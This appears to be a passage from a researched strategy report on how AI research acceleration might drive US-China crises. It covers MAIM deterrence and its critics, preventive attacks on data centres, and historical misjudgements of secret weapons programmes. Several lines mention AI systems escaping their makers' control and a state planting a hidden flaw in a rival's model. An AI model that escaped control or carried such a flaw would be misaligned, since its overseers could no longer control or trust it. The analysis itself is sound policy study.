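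The group's dates have also shifted considerably. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little and expressed somewhat more confidence. Yet even the most aggressive forecast in August put the chance of the speed-up that the group thinks METR found three months later below 4%.

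Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. Most other people had expected too little progress. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

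### The case for a slower path

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that an intelligence explosion requires implausible assumptions about growth. He points to bottlenecks and argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. The usual example is chips, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Rendall and colleagues describe Thorstad's paper as possibly one of the two strongest sceptical pieces.

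The computing power needed for experiments is still the most likely bottleneck in AI research. Cotra's calculation supports this point as well as her own, because in it making researchers ten times faster only doubles progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the new evidence defeats the strongest version of the sceptical argument, because AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power stopping it. But a shortage could still appear later, which Davidson always found more plausible. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and calls it "far from inevitable". Lorica adds that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

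AI researchers were divided even before this evidence. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asking about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was a 41% to 60% chance that the argument is broadly correct. A president who asked for advice would probably hear both views from qualified experts.

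### How a lead grows

Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader and both have been moving at the same pace. The leader's research then becomes five times faster. Each month, the leader makes five months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes one, so the gap grows by four months. After *t* months, the gap is 6 + 4*t* months. It doubles to 12 months in six weeks and reaches 30 months after six months.

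| Leader's research speed | Added to the gap each month | Time for the gap to double | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 4 months | 6 weeks | 30 months |
| 10 times | 9 months | about 3 weeks | 60 months |

METR's estimate for Anthropic would put the company in the top row, but only if its rival had not sped up at all. If a foreign government took two months to notice a fivefold speed-up, the gap would be 14 months by then.

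The rival would probably speed up too. If it follows the same path six months later, its research becomes five times faster at the end of the sixth month, and the gap stays at 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival can now cover that gap in six months, so it is as far behind in calendar time as it was at the start. If the leader reaches a plateau, the rival catches up six months later. A decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on what the leader can do while it is ahead. Thirty months of progress might produce a weapon that disarms the rival, or it might produce better software that the military has not yet learned to use.

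### Buying time

If the speed of research sets the deadline, slowing research would delay it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

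The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the wait in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

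The model estimates a much smaller effect from Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks, with a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a little too low. The delay is short because research continues while the training run waits. A foreign government would therefore gain very little time from a promise to postpone a large training run, and would do better to ask what the company's existing models were still doing. All these figures are uncertain, and they come from a group whose model did not predict the speed-up METR reported in November.

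### Minutes, days and timetables

Governments have faced shorter deadlines. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner, so a president might have minutes to decide whether to retaliate. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum. Germany later gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, because German plans depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before the Russian army was ready. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 lasted thirteen days, from the morning John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles to Nikita Khrushchev's agreement to remove them.

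An AI crisis would probably give leaders at least as much time as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. In the example above, a six-month gap would grow during thirteen days of discussion to about 7.7 months with a fivefold speed-up, and to just under ten months with a tenfold one. Few leaders would have good reason to skip that discussion to keep the gap from growing by that much.

The Cuban crisis is also the closest match in that its deadline came from an intelligence estimate. On the first evening, the CIA's deputy director told Kennedy that the missiles could be operational within two weeks. Within days, analysts thought some were ready to fire. Kennedy kept a blockade in place and went on negotiating. But once the missiles were ready, attacking them was more dangerous, so his restraint doesn't prove that leaders will let a forecast deadline pass.

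The situation resembles 1914 in that leaders fear every day of waiting helps the other side. But generals in 1914 could use railway timetables to work out how far a day's delay would set them back, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. Historians also disagree about how far the timetables forced leaders to act. Marc Trachtenberg, for example, argues that the leaders understood what mobilisation meant and chose it.

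A forecast seems likely to put less pressure on leaders than an approaching missile. Leaders can believe a false forecast of an intelligence explosion for years, whereas a false missile alarm ends within the hour, when nothing lands. A president who dislikes one date can also find a respectable forecaster with a later one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and points out that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. Such shifts can also bring a deadline closer, so a government that thought it had two years could read one report and conclude that it had less than one.

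### Strike or freeze

Kennedy thought haste would have made him more aggressive. In a television interview that December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours. The political scientist Ole Holsti, who studied the diplomatic documents of 1914, found that leaders under growing pressure saw their own options narrowing but thought their enemies still had plenty. An American or Chinese president in that state of mind might see an attack as the only option left and expect the rival to back down.

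Doubting a warning is just as familiar a reaction as rushing to act on it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Leaders with an ambiguous report and only bad options may keep asking for another assessment. An attack on data centres also needs targets, plans and some confidence that the model weights are not stored elsewhere, so a government that had not prepared might be unable to act in time even if it wanted to.

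The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann offered an explanation for both rushed and delayed decisions in *Decision Making* (1977). People who believe a good solution exists but have too little time to find it tend to seize on whatever promises quick relief. People who have lost hope of a good solution put the decision off, pass it to someone else or persuade themselves that the danger is small. A vague forecast with no attractive response seems more likely to produce delay, while a general who says a strike will work this week but not next could produce a rushed decision.

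A government that put off the decision for months might have to rush it if it then learned that its last chance was about to pass. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions, and that leaders under pressure could misjudge a flood of AI-generated data. They add that states losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Once either side put its nuclear forces on alert, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real, even if they had spent months arguing about research speeds.

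## Strategic analysis: deterrence by threatened sabotage and the alternatives

Months of warning would give a worried government time to threaten an attack before launching one. The best-known plan for using such threats is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025. Under MAIM, any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. Researchers at RAND and several smaller institutes have since criticised the idea, and Hendrycks has answered many of their objections.

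### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, whether or not anyone plans for it, because AI projects depend on huge data centres that foreign states can find, hack and bomb. They recommend that governments accept this, discuss what would provoke sabotage, and keep their own projects vulnerable enough that sabotage remains a real threat.

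Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the prediction to three claims. Delaney puts the United States in the lead and China behind, but says the roles could be swapped.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

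Delaney thinks the three claims are 70%, 60% and 60% likely, in that order, which gives about a 25% chance that all three are true. These are one researcher's guesses. They also imply, though he does not say so, about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. In some of those cases the Americans would carry on in better-protected data centres, and others could end in war.

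The sabotage would come in steps. The lowest step is espionage, which both countries already practise. The next steps are covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then open cyberattacks and physical sabotage, then missile strikes on data centres and their power supply. The highest step is a wider war, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government would normally start low and escalate only if the rival carried on, which leaves room to negotiate between steps. But a covert attack is a poor warning, because if the rival's engineers blame a software fault for the failed training run, the attacker has gained some time without telling the rival to stop.

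Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers rested on mutual assured destruction, the threat to retaliate with second-strike forces. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state instead threatens preventive sabotage, before its rival has attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A nuclear deterrent has failed if anyone has to use it, but a state might have to carry out some of its MAIM threats before a rival believed the rest.

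Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and argues that AI does not clearly meet any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A missile launch | Some level of AI progress that nobody has defined |
| A visible trigger | Sensors detect a launch | Rivals may miss the progress or misjudge it |
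| A known attacker | Obvious | A cyberattack may have no clear author |
| A force that survives a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
| A response that works | Near-certain devastation | The victim may rebuild or move its work elsewhere |
| Weapons that stay under control | Very likely | An AI system might escape its makers |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Few governments have considered it |

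Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these conditions matter for retaliation but not for MAIM. A state need not survive a first strike to sabotage a project, and the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They add that mutual assured destruction has lasted for decades with some of its textbook conditions under strain. This reply deals fairly well with attribution and surviving forces, but it leaves open whether a rival could detect the trigger and whether the sabotage would work.

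MAIM helps crisis stability in one way. A country that loses its data centres still has its missiles and hackers, so it can hit the attacker's data centres in return, and neither side gains much by attacking a day before the other. This would change if AI became the main defence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. The rival would then be under the most pressure to attack in the last few weeks before that point, when it had the least time to check its intelligence reports.

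### Would superintelligence defeat a nuclear arsenal?

China has much less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons would still protect it from an American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think those weapons might not be enough. They worry less about any particular new weapon than about how fast a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and field new ones.

Fearon takes the opposite view in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that an attacker would struggle to get everything right without a test, and that a defender can build decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its launch systems off any network. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead, he argues, could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction, or to turn societies against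 themselves.

Delaney largely agrees about the weapons. Even far-fetched schemes for jamming every missile launcher at once would probably leave dozens of warheads that could still be launched. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. With a decisive advantage, the leading state would almost certainly get its way in a confrontation, but it might still lose some cities or years of profitable trade. Only an overwhelming advantage would let it prevail with almost no losses. A United States that could defeat China only by accepting such losses might decide not to try, though Chinese leaders could hardly count on that.

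Fearon seems to have the stronger argument over a period of months. A disarming system designed by a superintelligence would still need factories, deployment and some evidence that it worked. Given a few years, a threatened state could also build more submarines and mobile launchers, which would be less risky than bombing American data centres. Fearon's argument is weaker against forms of dominance short of conquest. A rival with cyberweapons that China could not counter and an economy growing several times faster than China's could extract major concessions without threatening Chinese missiles.

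Leaders act on what they believe, and the evidence suggests that China's leaders do not yet expect a rival's AI to overwhelm them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, reports that Chinese experts mostly view the competition as gradual and put as much weight on applying AI as on having the best model. Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert as American ones. That may be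 true of the analysts, but a president or party leader would have to approve a missile strike.

### Could a rival see the threshold?

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists, and say that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were building the next generation by themselves. But a foreign government would probably see the same buildings and electricity use whether Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research, as the company reported in September, or all of it.

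In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that this red line also comes too late. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Abecassis says that once a developer has systems able to automate research, only a short step separates acceptable use from a decisive advantage. A state could also approach the line in small increments, none of which would justify an attack on its own. Moving the line back to the abilities that make such research possible does not help much, because training a model to program better also makes it a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they often find ways to get more out of a model after training it.

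Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but gets them only if the rival believes the threat. To avoid this problem, the state might have to threaten something it can already see, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets unconnected with AI.

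In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes that poor visibility would cause. In one example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is pulling ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the service, and China retaliates. In the other, American spies miss a new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

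Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. First, chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count but are poor guides to progress, which also depends on algorithms and data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than American ones. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for an intelligence agency to follow. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to copy it, so monitoring can provoke the rival. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower.

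Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that it comes with any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which gives rivals time to notice. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russian pilots fly more cautiously near NATO countries than they would if NATO never shot anything down.

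These comparisons are limited because automated research may not produce an event as recognisable as a blackout or a drone over a border. Both sides know when one of those has happened, even if neither could have said beforehand what would cross the line. Governments would misread each other's AI programmes even without MAIM, but a government that has publicly promised sabotage and trained people to carry it out is more likely to act on a mistaken report and to feel that its reputation requires it. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side close to paranoia as it studies the other.

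### What sabotage would achieve

The critics' most practical objection is that sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restore a copy saved before the damage. Malicious software that wrecked the chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and operators could switch the machines off before it had spread far. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

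According to Rehman and colleagues, a missile attack by either country on hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland would require nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could spread its training over many sites or put data centres underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja think such protection would be slow and expensive. Leading data centres are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat, and a state could disrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney suggests that China could do subtler damage by planting a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claiming to have done so. American commanders might then not trust the model with anything important, and it would give no military advantage if the armed forces didn't use it.

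A delay can still help the rival a lot if the lead is short. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and sabotage halts its work for six months. A rival on the same path would catch up in that time, even if the leader's research had already become five times faster. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind. But the calculation assumes that China has enough chips to follow the same path and that the United States doesn't sabotage Chinese projects in return. If both sides stopped for six months, the gap would stay the same.

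Whether the threat would put a rival off in the first place is harder to answer. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state which gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state which ignores it and suffers an attack also loses its AI programme. So it may as well try. Let V be the value a state puts on getting superintelligence first, s the probability that sabotage stops the project, and K what the attempt costs whether or not it succeeds. If giving up is worth nothing, the threat works only if

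(1 − s) × V < K

With V at 100 and K at 10, sabotage would need more than a 90% chance of success. If the state also expected damage to its cities or its trade, K might be 40, and a chance above 60% would be enough. MIRI also concludes that with stakes this high, the threat to spoil a project is too weak by itself, so the threatening state has to add punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war. A government that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would put V lower, and a milder threat might be enough.

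Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres and might choose less alarming methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and kept hardening its sites, its rivals would at least have a clearer idea of its intentions. Threats could plausibly slow a race in this way, but each side would also become steadily surer that the other is hostile.

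MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which foreign governments can monitor. Everyone would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. A state would also have to threaten force over a factory that might never do any harm, years before the danger meant to justify it, and few governments today would believe such a threat.

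### Would the leader back down?

If China began to sabotage American projects, Delaney thinks the United States would probably settle, because the American public does not care much about world dominance and would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. A China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own work, which would make a bargain easier to defend in Washington. But hawks might call any agreement surrender, and American officials might take the early attacks for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action.

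China might never attempt sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear war. Governments also regard training a model as a legitimate business and firing a missile at a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. Governments may eventually accept that argument, but in the middle of a crisis they would have to act under existing norms.

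Delaney argues that whether anyone should want MAIM to work depends on three judgements: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely engineers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one shared with China. A fairly high risk of war could be acceptable to someone who thinks safety is almost hopeless without a long pause, but not to someone who expects engineers to succeed without one.

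### Who would attack whom

Most of the argument over MAIM assumes that the state falling behind would attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also considered attacks by the leading state. They identified the variables that make preventive war more likely, applied them to AGI and worked through three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding.

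Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well various preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making intolerable demands, even without using force. According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Slow adoption by armies and businesses lowers the risk, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up.

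One plausible reason the stronger side would be more likely to attack is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The stronger side may also have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation. Under the earlier rule that an attack is worthwhile when q × s × L > C, these advantages could lead it to attack even if the loss it wants to prevent is smaller. Suppose a state without AGI sets q and s at 0.5, L at 100 and C at 40. The expected benefit is 25, which is less than C, so it holds back. A state that has AGI and sees a rival about to match it might set q at 0.9, s at 0.8, L at only 50 and C at 20. The expected benefit is then 36, which is more than C, so it attacks.

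Rendall and colleagues also think an attack is unlikely. They worry most about the case the RAND study considers less likely, in which a state attacks to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The two judgements are compatible, and together they suggest that a second crisis could follow the first. If the United States built AGI first and China did nothing, the United States would then have to decide what to do about a Chinese project a few months behind. Both judgements rest on reasoning about how states usually behave, so neither includes a numerical probability.

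Clark concludes from the RAND study that the leaders who take the technology most seriously are the most likely to go to war over it, which is awkward because governments ought to understand something this important. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might favour policies such as making China more aware of the dangers of a race. On the RAND analysis, that could make an attack more likely, unless China learned mainly that superintelligence might escape everyone's control.

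### Resilience and restraint

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts ways to avert an attack on AI projects into three groups. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, which is difficult if the attack is small or the attacker is unknown. Or it can offer the rival something, such as openness or shared technology, that makes peace more attractive than an attack. Most alternatives to MAIM combine the first and third approaches.

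Mazarr's version, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would invest in intelligence about Chinese AI, keep its own research from falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population to withstand attacks by AI from any source. Mazarr thinks resilience is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War. In his view, stability came from neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, and MAIM reverses this by making first strikes the policy.

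Much of this rests on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no moment at which one side could impose its will. If so, a preventive attack would gain little, and terrorists and accidents are the more pressing dangers. METR's finding about Anthropic complicates this argument. Faster research need not cause a sudden change in military power, but some foreign analysts would see a doubling of the pace within one company as the beginning of one. Mazarr concedes that a single clear threshold could change how both governments think.

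Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026) also relies on resilience. They see the danger in the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy would make the AI ecosystem resilient enough to deter conflict without interrupting American progress. It is again modeled on the Cold War, when the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so had less reason to panic.

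Advocates of resilience and advocates of MAIM therefore want opposite things for data centres. The RAND study on preventive attack, as quoted by Clark, calls for "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily fortified race would invite panic. Delaney lists, among the policies that follow from preferring MAIM, forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening inside.

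Cold War experience supports both sides of this dispute. The superpowers protected their nuclear forces and mostly left their cities exposed, and each found some reassurance in both facts. A data centre resembles a city if exposing it is meant to discourage reckless behaviour, and a missile submarine if the state needs it to defend itself. When the protection is built probably matters more than which analogy fits. Protecting data centres well before anyone was afraid would remove one temptation to attack, but suddenly fortifying them after a rival had become alarmed would look like preparation for a breakout and could lead the rival to attack before the work was finished.

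Promises of restraint face a commitment problem because nobody could hold the United States to a pledge never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. A US president can normally serve at most eight years, so Chinese leaders would also have to trust successors they could not yet identify. Even a government that stayed in office might change its aims after gaining new power.

Delaney describes one possible way round this, which is to build the promise into the AI. American developers would train their models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to make a new model without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint. China would also have to verify that the models contained the rule and that nobody could train it out, and no method for doing so exists yet. It would be easier for a government to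 avoid using new AI weapons to bully weaker countries, as Mazarr suggests, and to share the economic gains early enough for the rival to have something to lose. These steps would not remove the rival's fear, but they could reduce how bad it expects defeat to be, which is one factor in whether it attacks.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI's civilian and military uses are too closely mixed for ordinary arms control. They instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance with separate hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from rich markets. This could reduce some misunderstandings between armed forces. It would help less in a crisis over self-improvement, because the system that alarmed the rival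 would be a civilian company's AI research assistant, already correctly labelled as civilian.

### If China is the one ahead

A CNAS report considers how the United States should prepare for the possibility that China reaches AGI first. It divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is very close to it, one has it, and both have it. The phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. To gain power from AGI, a country would still have to find tasks that the system could do at a reasonable cost, and some of those efforts would fail.

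Even so, the report recommends that American officials run an exercise on when and how to halt a Chinese AGI project. It recommends considering military strikes, among other options, on the data centres behind a Chinese system, possibly before China has finished it. Such strikes became less far-fetched when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. The report also recommends that American officials prepare to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds, and set up channels with Beijing to discuss AGI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in May and told their representatives to arrange further talks.

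These recommendations are hard to combine. An exercise would probably show American officials how little they could see and how few targets they could hit, and it is much better to learn that before a crisis. But Chinese officials can also read the report, and an American effort to plan an intervention and steal Chinese models would make Beijing less willing to show its progress in the talks. Without better information, the planners would not know when to intervene.

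### Fast or slow

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the same RAND collection that a faster race could be safer, whereas MAIM is meant to slow the race down. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend and so assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union went through such a period from 1945 to 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If development moved quickly and in the open, states would spend less time guessing. AGI might then help prevent crises, because governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

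Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger. AI companies that once held back new models for months now often give outside testers days or weeks, and the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can follow, and a war started to stop a rival from deploying an AI that could cancel out a nuclear deterrent. Strategists had many years to work out the rules of nuclear deterrence, but the situation with AI could change within weeks.

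Kreps's argument addresses private information but not the commitment problem. A government that correctly expects a rival to overtake it next year has no misunderstanding to correct, and in Powell's model the speed of the change makes war attractive. Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments and leading companies can observe one another's progress reasonably well. The forecasts from late 2026 put AGI much sooner, and METR's most informative evidence about Anthropic is not public. A fast race without that openness would have both the commitment problem and the private information problem.

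Some of Brundage's dates were too early. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, but OpenAI's agents still fell short of that in autumn 2026, according to the company's own figures. His argument about haste does not depend on the exact year. He proposes that governments agree on minimum standards for safety and security, check that others comply, and give countries and companies a reason to take part. He also notes that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed them they needed one.

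## History: misjudging a rival's secret weapons programme

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project would rely on an estimate of how advanced the project was. Critics of MAIM doubt that anyone could make that estimate well. Governments have made similar estimates about secret weapons programmes since the 1940s. Some of the most important estimates greatly exaggerated the danger, and others missed a programme that was huge or nearly finished.

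These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they cannot show how often such estimates fail. Some estimates were right. In September 1964, American officials publicly predicted China's first nuclear test about two weeks before it took place. Still, the failures show how capable people with real evidence can reach false conclusions.

### The German and Soviet bombs

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the Allies spent most of the Second World War afraid that Germany would build the first atomic bomb. In June 1942 the American physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. The German army had already concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that same June,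 and the programme stayed small and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Much of the Allies' evidence was accurate. Germany had Heisenberg, had seized a large stock of uranium in Belgium, and was ordering more heavy water, which some reactors need, from a plant in Norway. This evidence was as consistent with a modest reactor project as with a bomb project. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted proof, and American officers prepared radiation detectors for the Normandy landings in case the Germans had contaminated the beaches with radioactive material. In November 1944 an American mission reached Strasbourg and found the proof in the papers of one of Heisenberg's colleagues. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, described the mission in *Alsos* (1947). The American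 project continued, although the physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter.

American intelligence then underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet test and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The test took place on 29 August 1949. CIA analysts repeated this estimate on 20 September, when other officials were already studying radioactive debris that an American aircraft had collected over the Pacific.

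Groves had believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. *Stalin and the Bomb* (David Holloway, 1994) describes how the Soviet Union mined poor ore at home and got more from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had also given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. The CIA's forecast therefore assumed a slower route than the one Soviet scientists took. Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

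### Bombers, missiles and microbes

The shock of 1949 probably helps explain why American estimates in the 1950s were so high. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, foreign observers counted far more new long-range bombers than they expected. According to a widely repeated account, the same aircraft flew past twice. Analysts also overestimated how fast Soviet factories would build the planes, and forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960. It built fewer than 200. American U-2 spy planes began to reveal the mistake in 1956, but that year Congress gave the air force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested.

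After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts thought it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories produced rockets like sausages. The analysts' mistake, known as mirror-imaging, was to assume that a rival would do what their own side would do in its place. They expected Khrushchev to deploy missiles as fast as he could, but he deployed only a handful of the first, clumsy model and waited for better ones. In September 1961, once satellites had photographed much of the country, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

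Politics sustained the belief in a missile gap. The US air force wanted more missiles and gave higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than the army and navy did, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles eventually hurt him. American officials announced in October 1961 that the United States was well ahead, and historians count Khrushchev's actual shortage of missiles among his reasons for sending some to Cuba the next year.

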